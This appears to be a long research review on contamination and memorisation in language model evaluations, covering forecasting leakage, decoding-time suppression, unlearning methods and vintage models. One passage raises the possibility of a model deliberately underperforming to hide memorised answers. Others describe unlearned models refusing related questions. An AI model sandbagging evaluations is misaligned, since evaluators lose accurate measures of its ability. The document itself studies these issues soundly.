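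A single answer is rarely conclusive either, so the evidence for leakage is the average over hundreds of questions. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini model gave 10 to 20% as a rough starting point for such conflicts and then answered 4%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer came from a memorised outcome and the reasoning was fitted to it, though a well-informed person could also have answered 4% at the start of 2023.

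### Were the newer questions harder?

The gap would also appear if the newer questions were harder. Paleka and colleagues point out that Brier scores depend on how often events of a given kind happen. A forecaster who knows only that frequency, *b*, has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A set with more unlikely events would therefore produce better scores even if the forecasting were no better.

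To check for this, Li and colleagues looked at the predictions human forecasters on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question. The humans scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which probably comes from the prompts without a date limit, because it is much larger than the gaps reported with one. Even a gap of 0.064 is about six times the human gap.

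The human comparison doesn't account for the difficulty added by the date limit itself. A model that kept to the limit would have to forecast the events of 2023 from the start of that year, but those of 2025 from two years away. The human forecasters made their predictions when each question opened, so they didn't have this handicap on the newer questions. Some gap would therefore probably remain even if the model kept to the limit perfectly.

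A natural experiment avoids this problem because two models answer the same questions. GPT-5.1's cutoff was September 2024, and the paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Events in the last quarter of 2024 therefore came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek's. On questions about these events, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general, since it did slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen resolved (0.23 against 0.21). Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

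This still compares two models that differ in much more than their cutoffs, and DeepSeek may just have been better at that quarter's topics. It may also have learned about the weeks before an event, such as the final opinion polls, without learning the outcome. Such knowledge would help less than remembering the outcome, but using it would still break an instruction to use nothing from after 2022. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the instruction fails than of how many points remembered outcomes add.

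### What GPT-4o remembers about the economy

Economists have a particular interest in the problem because many of them use language models to "forecast" past markets. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much of this history GPT-4o had memorised, using a version with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They gave it the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the value on that date. They also showed it front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when each had appeared.

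| Task | Measure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate in a given month | Average error, percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Closing level of the S&P 500 share index on a given day | Average error, % | 0.61 | 16.87 |
| The same, with the previous two days' levels supplied | Average error, % | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The same, with the previous two days' levels supplied | Right direction, % | 80.8 | 54.4 |
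| Date of a day's headlines | Right month and year, % | 90.4 | 20.7 |

A small error alone proves little, as the third row shows, because the index seldom moves far in a day and anyone who knows yesterday's level can come close to today's. The direction of the change is a better test, and after the cutoff GPT-4o predicted it little better than chance.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for quarterly US economic growth. Its answers fell on the correct side of 2.5% for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of those from 2011 to 2023, so the instruction appeared to have no effect. After the model's real cutoff, the share was 40%, though this covers only about six quarters.

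The 98.0% comes from the least effective version of the instruction, which appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). When the user's message repeated it, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13. The instruction clearly had an effect, but an evaluator can't score refusals as forecasts. In another test, the user's message told the model to use no information from the day in question or later, and its average error on the S&P 500 rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

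### Why a worse forecast proves nothing

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no wording of the instruction could solve the problem. Let *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> be the weights that training on text up to date *t* would have produced, and *θ* the weights of the real model, which also learned from later text. A researcher who wants to know what a model would have forecast at *t* needs the answer that *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> would give to a question *Q*, but can observe only the answer that *θ* gives when *Q* is accompanied by an instruction *P* to ignore anything after *t*.

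A correct answer may come from skill or from recall, and a wrong one may be a forecasting error or an imitation of a forecaster of the time. For example, a model asked to predict from the standpoint of 2006 whether American house prices will collapse may answer "no" because it remembers that most experts expected no collapse. Every answer is therefore compatible with every possible answer from *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>. In statistical terms, the model's forecasting skill is "not identified" for any period that its training data covers.

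A remaining gap between equally hard sets of questions, which is what Li and colleagues tested for, therefore shows that the instruction has failed, but the absence of a gap doesn't prove that it worked. The model might still have the outcomes memorised and be making its answers worse by about the right amount.

The argument is strict because it allows no assumptions about how models behave. If an evaluator assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard and that a model never deliberately does worse than it could, the gap becomes a reasonable estimate of average inflation, though it still doesn't show which forecasts the model remembered.

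The same objection applies to masking company names and to training a model to forget, unless researchers can check what the model still remembers. The objection does not apply to tasks whose answers don't depend on later events, such as copying a company's name from a report. It does apply to judging whether a 2007 article on housing sounds optimistic, because a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may rate the article as more worrying than a reader would have at the time.

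Lopez-Lira and colleagues also criticise the common compromise of reporting results from the training period and adding a small test on later data as a check. Suppose a model gets 80% of 400 older questions right, but its real accuracy on new ones is 65%. With 20 new questions, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a standard test would miss the 15-point drop more often than it found it. If there are enough new questions to be informative, researchers should make them the main test. Otherwise, they need a model with an earlier training cutoff.

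### Leaks that a cutoff does not stop

Choosing events from after the cutoff doesn't remove every leak. Paleka and colleagues list several ways the answer can still reach the model, and some would affect even a model that had never seen the outcome.

An evaluator's choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and the evaluator uses the question in 2025 because its answer is now known. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. They propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

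Questions that a language model writes from old news articles have another flaw, because news mostly reports things that happened. One such question is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one dataset of this kind and gave it no news to read. It scored up to 80% on later four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, but only 55% on ordinary Metaculus questions with two possible answers.

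If the model can search the web, the evaluator usually restricts the search to pages from before the forecast date. Later information can still get through because some pages are misdated or were updated afterwards. The search ranking can also leak information, because it reflects what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

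Stated cutoffs are not exact either. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November instead of October, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues accept that this could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November meeting. A system prompt can also contain recent news. One for Claude reportedly included the winner of the 2024 US election, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release, when its weights are normally fixed.

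Another weakness of comparing models with human forecasters is that a model trained on the crowd's probabilities can match human performance by copying them. Many questions stay open for years, and the probabilities are public throughout.

### Suppressing a recalled answer as the model writes

Evaluators can also intervene in decoding, the step at which a model picks each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so the answer is the same each time, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary. A model that has memorised an answer usually assigns a very high probability to each of its tokens, and its sampled answers tend to be near-copies of its greedy one.

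Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, used this in a method called TED. It samples 50 answers to each question and discards duplicates and any answer within two token edits of the greedy one. It then scores the rest, on the assumption that they show what the model can do without recall. In one test, a model solved 21.9% of the problems before training on them and 93.0% after seeing them 20 times in training. TED reduced the second score to 30.8% and the first only slightly, to 20.9%.

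TED needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. But it suits only long answers. If a model answers the pencil question with the single token "19", every other one-token answer is one edit away, so TED would discard them all.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, act while the model is writing. Their method first produces a greedy answer and calculates its average entropy per token, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is completely sure. Low entropy counts as a sign of contamination. The number of tokens to block is

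*n* = round[(1 − entropy / 2) × *T*]

where *T* is the maximum for the type of task, 4 for programming and 7 for arithmetic. With an entropy of 0.5 on a programming task, *n* is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The model then starts again, but at each of the first three positions it has to take its second choice. After that it continues greedily.

Heavy contamination raised CodeLlama's score on a set of programming exercises from 31.1% to 87.0%, and blocking lowered it to 27.1%. On GSM8K, contamination raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 55.5% to 99.3%, and blocking lowered it to 48.8%. TED failed badly on GSM8K, leaving Llama's score at 5.0%, while the clean model's sampled answers scored 71.9%.

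Blocking also lowers the scores of models that have memorised nothing. The clean Llama 3.1 fell from 55.5% to 47.5%, and a clean CodeGen model fell from 16.5% to 7.3% on the programming exercises. A model can predict its next word with high confidence because it can solve the problem, and the entropy measure doesn't distinguish this from recall.

### The right average with the wrong answers

Hou and colleagues judged their method by how close the treated model's overall score came to the clean model's. In August 2026, the two lead researchers and others rejected this measure in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the treated model solves one question 60 percentage points less often than the clean model and another 60 points more often, the overall gap is zero. Sun and colleagues had raised a similar objection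 to judging reworded questions by overall accuracy.

The new measure compares the models one question at a time. Let *c* be the share of the clean model's 50 sampled answers that are correct, and *u* the same share for the treated model. The researchers calculate |*u* − *c*| for every question, average it within groups of questions with similar values of *c*, and then average the group results.

The grouping prevents a method from scoring well by making the model fail every question. The clean Llama 2 model in the study solved only about 22% of GSM8K questions on average, so without the grouping, such a method would be off by only 22 points per question, compared with 38 for no treatment. With the grouping, it is off by 49 points and ranks last.

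The study also introduces RailCap, a method that stores the contaminated model's greedy answer and compares sampled answers with it as the model writes them. Whenever the last four tokens match four consecutive tokens in the greedy answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the token that comes next in the greedy answer to that of the runner-up. For example, if that token has a probability of 90%, the runner-up 6% and all the others together 4%, the probabilities after rescaling are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.

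The table shows the remaining gap, in percentage points, between the GSM8K scores of Llama 2 and its clean version. "Shortcut neuron patching" suppresses the internal units that seem to carry memorised answers.

| Treatment | Gap in overall score | Average gap per question, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| TED | 28.1 | 32.5 |
| LNE-Blocking | 2.4 | 29.3 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 18.1 | 24.8 |
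| RailCap | 7.3 | 19.1 |

LNE-Blocking almost restored the overall score but barely improved results on individual questions. RailCap had the smallest gap per question for all three models, whether they had trained on the test questions themselves or on paraphrases. When the models had trained on paraphrases, LNE-Blocking was worse than no treatment for all three.

RailCap is still far from restoring the clean model. About half of its 19.1-point gap is remaining inflation, and the other half is lost accuracy on questions that the clean model solved more often. Chance accounts for a small part of the gap, since two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differ by about 4 points per question before grouping. The gap also includes any change in accuracy that the extra training caused on the 659 questions that had not leaked. Hou and colleagues designed both the measure and the method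 that does best on it, so an independent test would be valuable.

All of these experiments used fairly small models that the researchers had contaminated themselves, so they had a clean version for comparison. An evaluator of a commercial model has no clean version and can't tell whether a treated score is too high or too low. LNE-Blocking and RailCap also need the model's token probabilities during decoding, which companies may not provide.

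Both methods steer the model away from one particular sequence of words, so they suit memorised text better than memorised facts. If an evaluator blocks "Canberra" as the first word of an answer, the model can still write "The capital is Canberra". A model that has stored an election result as a fact could likewise state it in other words.

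## Unlearning chosen knowledge before the test

Unlearning tries to remove a memorised answer by changing the model's weights, whereas blocking the answer while the model writes leaves it in the weights. Researchers developed unlearning mainly to delete private data, copyrighted text and dangerous information. An evaluator could use it to remove an answer and then see whether the model can work it out.

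How much a model must unlearn depends on the purpose of the test. To get an honest score on a leaked benchmark, the evaluator only needs to remove the leaked items. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) describes a method that requires neither a clean model nor a list of the leaked items. Testing whether a model could have discovered a famous result is much harder, because the training data contains many explanations of the result in different forms.

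### How the methods work

An evaluator starts with two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Training then minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *λ* *L*<sub>retain</sub>

A larger *λ* gives more weight to keeping the rest. The methods differ mainly in how they define *L*<sub>forget</sub>.

Ordinary training lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and gradient ascent raises this value for the forget set. If the model gives "19" a probability of 90%, −log *p* is 0.11. At 1% it is 4.6, and at 0.01% it is 9.2. Because −log *p* has no upper limit, training can keep lowering the probability long after the model has stopped answering "19", and every step changes weights that other abilities may depend on. The retain term is meant to limit this damage.

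In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried gradient ascent with a retain term on a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations. The forget set was multiplication and division, and the retain set was addition and subtraction. They ran only ten training steps, with various learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

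| Learning rate, in millionths | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 7 | 90.8 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 74.8 | 0 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 0 |
| 30 | 80.3 | 28.0 |

Raising the rate from 7 to 8 almost completely removed the model's ability to multiply. A rate of 20 also destroyed most of its ability to add, yet a rate of 30 did not. An evaluator therefore can't predict the right setting and has to measure both abilities after every run.

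Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes less hard as the answer fades. It compares the current probability of the stored answer, *p*, with the probability *p*<sub>0</sub> that the original model gave it:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = (2/*β*) log[1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup>]

The constant *β* controls how quickly the push weakens. With *β* = 1, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start, 18% as strong once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 2% as strong at a hundredth. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes NPO as more stable than gradient ascent, which can damage the knowledge a model is supposed to keep.

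A different approach is to change the model's activations, the internal values it calculates on the way to an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises

*L* = ‖*h*(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c**u*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²

Here *h* is the activations in a chosen layer of the model, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is the activations in the same layer of the original model. For an example from the forget set, *x*<sub>f</sub>, the first term pulls the activations towards a vector of length *c* in a random direction *u*. For an example from the retain set, *x*<sub>r</sub>, the second term keeps the activations close to their original values. After successful training, the pencil question produces activations from which the later layers cannot compute the answer "19".

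*RA²* (2026) pulls the activations for forgotten material towards those for retained material. Reversing the force to push the activations away still made the model forget, but the model did worse on harmless questions in related contexts.

### TOFU and the model that never learned

To judge whether unlearning has worked, an evaluator needs to know how a model without the knowledge would behave. For real facts, such a model rarely exists. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues, avoids this problem by using 4,000 questions about fictitious authors, such as where Chukwu Akabueze was born. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then make it unlearn some of them. They train another copy on only the remaining authors. If unlearning has worked, the two copies should behave alike.

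TOFU tests only whether a model has forgotten facts about invented authors. It can't show whether the model can re-derive those facts, because nobody can work out details such as where an invented author was born. Wang and colleagues also note that neither TOFU nor MUSE, a similar benchmark, tests whether a model could reconstruct the unlearned knowledge from related knowledge it still has.

### Yang's proposal

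Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using unlearning to test scientific discovery. An ablation experiment removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. Here, the evaluator chooses a known result, such as a theorem or an algorithm, removes it from the model, and asks the model to derive it again.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which finds a string of characters in a longer text. Suppose the string is ABABC and the text is ABABABC. The first four letters match, but the fifth letter of the text is A instead of C. A simple program would go back to the second letter of the text and start again. The last two letters matched, AB, are also the first two letters of the string, so KMP keeps them as matched and continues from the third letter of the string without going back in the text. Before searching, it builds a table of the overlap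 length at each position in the string, here 0, 0, 1, 2, 0. Its running time grows with the sum of the lengths of the string and the text, whereas the simple program's can grow with their product.

The evaluator would have to remove more than the algorithm's name and code. The full set to remove, which Yang calls the forget-closure, consists of the target result and every paraphrase, lemma and chain of facts from which the model could recover it. The examples below illustrate its parts for KMP.

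| Part of the forget-closure | Example for KMP |
|---|---|
| Direct statements | The published algorithm, its proof and its code |
| Paraphrases | The same method described under another name |
| Lemmas and building blocks | How to compute the table of overlaps |
| Chains of reasoning | The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which searches for many strings at once and becomes KMP when there is only one |
| Other forms with the same result | A state machine that makes the same matches |

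After removing the knowledge, the evaluator checks for leakage by asking about the target in paraphrased and indirect ways, examining the activations for traces of it, and testing whether a little extra training or prompting brings it back. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a later benchmark, also covers multi-step reasoning and recovery of the removed knowledge.

Finally, the model receives only permitted axioms and tools and has to derive the result. For a theorem, the evaluator runs the model's formal proof through a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step. For KMP, the evaluator runs the model's program on hidden test cases and measures its running time. Yang also recommends testing the model on unrelated questions to check that unlearning has not damaged its general ability.

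Yang's position paper reports no experiments and does not settle where the forget-closure ends. Yang expects the model to reason about prefixes of the string while deriving KMP, but the overlap table is that kind of reasoning and makes up most of the algorithm.

### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested the proposal by unlearning 20 algorithms, one at a time, in three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

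They first taught the model to answer as if it had never heard of the algorithm. To get suitable answers, they replaced the algorithm's name in questions with a random string, recorded the original model's replies, and put the name back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times and is trained towards the answers with higher rewards. Another language model gave a reward of 1 to answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 to all others.

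In the test, each model had to write a program that met a time limit chosen to exclude slower methods. It had 128 attempts at each algorithm, across eight versions of the task, and up to 20 rounds per attempt to run and correct its program. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a general hint and with a step-by-step explanation of the method. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for two of the models.

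| Algorithm and its purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before | After | After, with steps explained | Gemma-4-12B, before | After | After, with steps explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman (compressing data) | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 100.0 | 55.5 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Euclid (greatest common divisor) | 100.0 | 37.5 | 86.7 | 98.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
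| KMP (string search) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| Hungarian (assigning tasks) | 44.5 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 80.7 | 30.1 | 72.5 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 73.2 |

Without hints, all three models failed on every attempt at nine of the algorithms, including KMP. The simpler algorithms were easier to recover. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited ability to invent foundational algorithms.

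Several of the results don't support that reading. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never solved the Strassen task before unlearning either, so its failure afterwards can't be attributed to unlearning. Gemma solved the Dijkstra task much more often after unlearning the algorithm, which forgetting can't explain. The retain set contained code and mathematics, so the extra training may have improved Gemma's programming. Each result also comes from a single unlearning run, and the learning-rate table above shows how much runs can differ.

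Hidden tests were also an imperfect way to judge programs. One task was to find the item that makes up more than half of a list. A program from Gemma picked 64 positions with a fixed random-number formula and checked the item at each. It passed every automatic test, but someone who knew the formula could build a list on which it would fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore read every accepted program and rejected those that didn't meet the requirements.

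### Every route to the answer

The question about Mira's 4 boxes of 6 pencils shows why the forget-closure is so hard to define. An evaluator can easily specify that the model should no longer answer "19", but the model can still calculate 24 − 5. The evaluator would have to remove that calculation too, and then 4 × 6 = 24, which the model could still work out by adding 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 or by counting. Removing every way of reaching 19 would mean removing multiplication and then addition, until the model had no means of answering the question.

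Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a definition that makes the problem exact. Let *K* be the facts a model knows and *R* the rules for combining them. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains those facts and everything that follows from them. If a method removes the facts *U*, it has deeply unlearned a target *T* when

*T* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

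That is, *T* no longer follows from what the model still knows. This is the right goal for a privacy request, but it would defeat a test of discovery, because a model can only re-derive a result that follows from its remaining knowledge. The evaluator has to remove whatever leads to the answer in a few steps but keep enough for a longer derivation. Yang's distinction between the forget-closure and the permitted axioms requires a boundary between what is removed and what is kept, but gives no rule for choosing it.

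A deleted fact can often be deduced from other facts by many routes, even short ones. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules connecting them. Under these rules, if Camila's husband is Xavier and Xavier is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. Hiding that last fact requires deleting it along with either of the other two, so there is more than one minimal set of facts to delete. For more than half of the targets, the researchers found between 6 and 17 such sets. They then tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. When used to delete a single fact, the methods either left a way to deduce it or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

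Wang and colleagues search for the routes automatically. Their method asks the model about the people or things in the target fact, decodes further candidates from its activations, and follows the connections. It then removes the cheapest set of facts that breaks every route it has found, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the *Harry Potter* novels, are siblings. The model could infer this from their father or their mother:

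| Route | Fact about Ron (confidence) | Fact about Ginny (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is the father of both | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Molly is the mother of both | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With these invented figures, the minimum cut removes the two facts about Ginny, which have a total weight of 1.50. The model can then no longer identify her parents.

Wang and colleagues report that models with 27 and 31 billion parameters could still reliably infer the target facts when only those facts were removed. Also cutting the routes by which the models could infer them deepened the forgetting without a collapse in other abilities. But they say that identifying all the related knowledge in a model is infeasible, and their search can miss routes. Family relationships are a favourable case because a short list of rules covers most of the ways to infer one, whereas no comparable list exists for the ways to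 derive a string-search algorithm.

### Silence without forgetting

A model that stops giving an answer may still store it. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) point out that NPO and several other methods train a model to refuse questions about the forgotten material instead of erasing it. They found that the refusals formed a recognisable pattern, which can reveal what the model was supposed to forget.

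Other remedies also act on the model's output. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the model learns to reply with its standard refusal after the word "Unfortunately", and omitting that word made the forgetting less complete. *Breaking Chains* (2024) splits a question into simpler ones and compares them with a stored list of forgotten facts to decide whether the model should answer. This may protect a secret, but it doesn't show an evaluator whether the model could derive the answer without that knowledge.

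Refusals can also extend to related questions. Au and colleagues describe models that were trained to forget the link between two entities and then refused other questions about one of them. If a model trained to forget KMP also refuses to discuss repeated patterns in strings, it will fail to derive the algorithm for a reason unrelated to its ability.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues has this weakness. Their reward instructions counted an answer as revealing the algorithm if it correctly described the core mechanism, even if it didn't name the algorithm or presented the mechanism as a fresh derivation. Training thus penalised the behaviour that they later tested for. The training questions were about concepts, whereas the test consisted of programming tasks. The models had not learned to refuse these tasks altogether, since they could often write the program once a hint had explained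 the steps. But a model that follows an explanation doesn't have to produce the mechanism itself, which is what training had discouraged.

### Relearning

Lee and colleagues showed that knowledge can remain in a model even when its outputs look exactly right. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle for every next token, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The researchers found the same result for multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

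Questions alone could not have revealed the difference, so Yang's audit, which uses paraphrases and indirect questions, is not sufficient. Briefly retraining the model is a more sensitive check, provided that the evaluator compares how quickly it relearns the knowledge with how quickly a model that never had the knowledge learns it.

It is less clear how much hidden knowledge matters in an evaluation. Nobody retrains the model during the test, so knowledge that surfaces only after retraining may not help it. But a model that reasons at length and tries one program after another has many chances to come across a stored idea and recognise it as right. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

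### Damage to what the derivation needs

Unlearning also weakens abilities that the evaluator wants to keep. Lee and colleagues also tried MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set. Its best setting cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, but it lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. RMU did worse on both, leaving accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 61.5% on addition and subtraction.

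A model that has lost the ability to multiply could still solve the pencil question by adding 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 and subtracting 5. This takes four operations, so if errors are independent, a model that gets 87.5% of additions and subtractions right will succeed about 59% of the time. At 79.5%, it will succeed only 40% of the time, even if it always uses repeated addition. An evaluator might conclude from the lower figure that the model couldn't find the method.

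Zhao and colleagues measured the damage from unlearning with programming and AIME 2025 mathematics problems. On average, Gemma's score fell from 71.8% to 65.8% in programming and from 82.2% to 68.0% in mathematics. After unlearning a method that restores text rearranged for compression, it scored 45.6% in mathematics. Gemma never re-derived that method without hints, but it had lost nearly half its mathematics score, so the failure might reflect a broader loss of ability.

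### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues also offer the strongest response to the problem of hidden knowledge. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". If the teacher has unlearned something and no longer shows it in its outputs, the student has nothing to learn it from. When Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned models into students with random starting weights, the students relearned the missing material much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without it.

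Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's own weights, *θ*, by mixing them with random noise *N*, and repairs the result by distillation:

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

The weights don't change when *α* = 0, and the student starts from random weights when *α* and *β* are both 1. A larger *α* removes hidden knowledge more thoroughly but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it.

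Those results come from models with 100 to 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B and tested forgetting with questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. For a frontier model, most evaluators couldn't afford even 60% of the cost of retraining, and a developer who could might prefer to leave the data out from the start.

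In distillation, the student also learns whatever facts the teacher can still state, including those from which the answer follows, and if the teacher refuses to discuss the subject, so will the student. Distillation removes knowledge that the teacher retains without revealing, but the evaluator still has to decide what belongs in the forget-closure and remove it without training the model to refuse.

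### Making success and failure informative

Yang treats a successful derivation as evidence that a model can generate knowledge, and a failure as evidence of a limit. But a model may succeed because unlearning left some of the knowledge intact, or fail because unlearning damaged the model or taught it to avoid the subject.

Zhao and colleagues call the success rate after unlearning an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent an algorithm, since leftover knowledge can only help. But damage and avoidance can lower the success rate, so the true rate could also be higher.

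Another of their experiments shows that a model can easily fail without losing any knowledge. They left the weights unchanged and only blocked the models from writing tokens that begin the names of algorithms. Success fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models. The block also covered some ordinary word beginnings, which slightly lowered the models' general scores. On Stoer–Wagner, a method for splitting a network at its weakest point, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 69.5% to zero. But on KMP, the same model still succeeded in 99.2% of attempts with names blocked, so its complete failure there after unlearning must have another cause.

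A control model of the same kind that never learned the target would make the results easier to interpret. If the unlearned model derives the result in 40% of attempts and the control in 10%, most of the success probably comes from leftover knowledge. If both succeed in 40%, that is good evidence that the model can work the result out.

The other control is a sham treatment, in which the evaluator applies the full unlearning procedure to an invented algorithm that is absent from the model's training data but that the model can sometimes derive. The training questions used for unlearning don't reveal how the algorithm works. Since there is no memorised knowledge of the algorithm to remove, any drop in how often the model derives it must come from damage or avoidance.

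| Success at deriving the invented algorithm | Untreated model | Treated model | What a failure on KMP would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment does little harm | 60% | 55% | The model probably can't derive KMP from what it still knows |
| Treatment does great harm | 60% | 5% | Nothing about its ability to derive KMP |

Zhao and colleagues used neither control. Their comparisons with the untreated models and with hints show that the models could write a KMP program when they knew the method or were told it, but they don't show whether the models could have invented it.

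The sham treatment needs only one more unlearning run for each model. The never-taught model takes much more compute, because for a real result like KMP the evaluator has to train a new model on filtered data, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. With less compute, the evaluator can test the unlearning procedure on an invented result, as TOFU does with invented authors. The evaluator teaches the result to one copy of a model, makes that copy unlearn it, and compares its attempts at a derivation with those of a copy that never learned it. This would show how far to trust the procedure, although a result added in a short round of training is probably easier to remove than one that appears throughout the original training data.

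## Training a model that never saw the answer

An evaluator can choose training text that never contained the answer, instead of removing the answer from a trained model. The simplest way is to use a vintage model, which is trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen historical date. If the date filter works, the training text contains neither the target result nor anything written about it later, so nobody has to list the forget-closure. The model also hasn't learned to avoid the subject, as a model may after unlearning.

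### The 1911 test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, January 2025) proposed giving an AI system the data that preceded a famous insight and seeing whether it reaches the same insight. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model with a 1911 training cutoff could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

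The cutoff year determines how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, though by only about half the amount in his final theory. A model trained on everything published by the end of 1911 would already have the central physical idea and would mainly need to find the equations that connect matter with the curvature of space and time. But Einstein wrote these papers in German. English text might contain only brief reports of them or nothing at all, so the same cutoff could be a much harder test for a model trained only on English.

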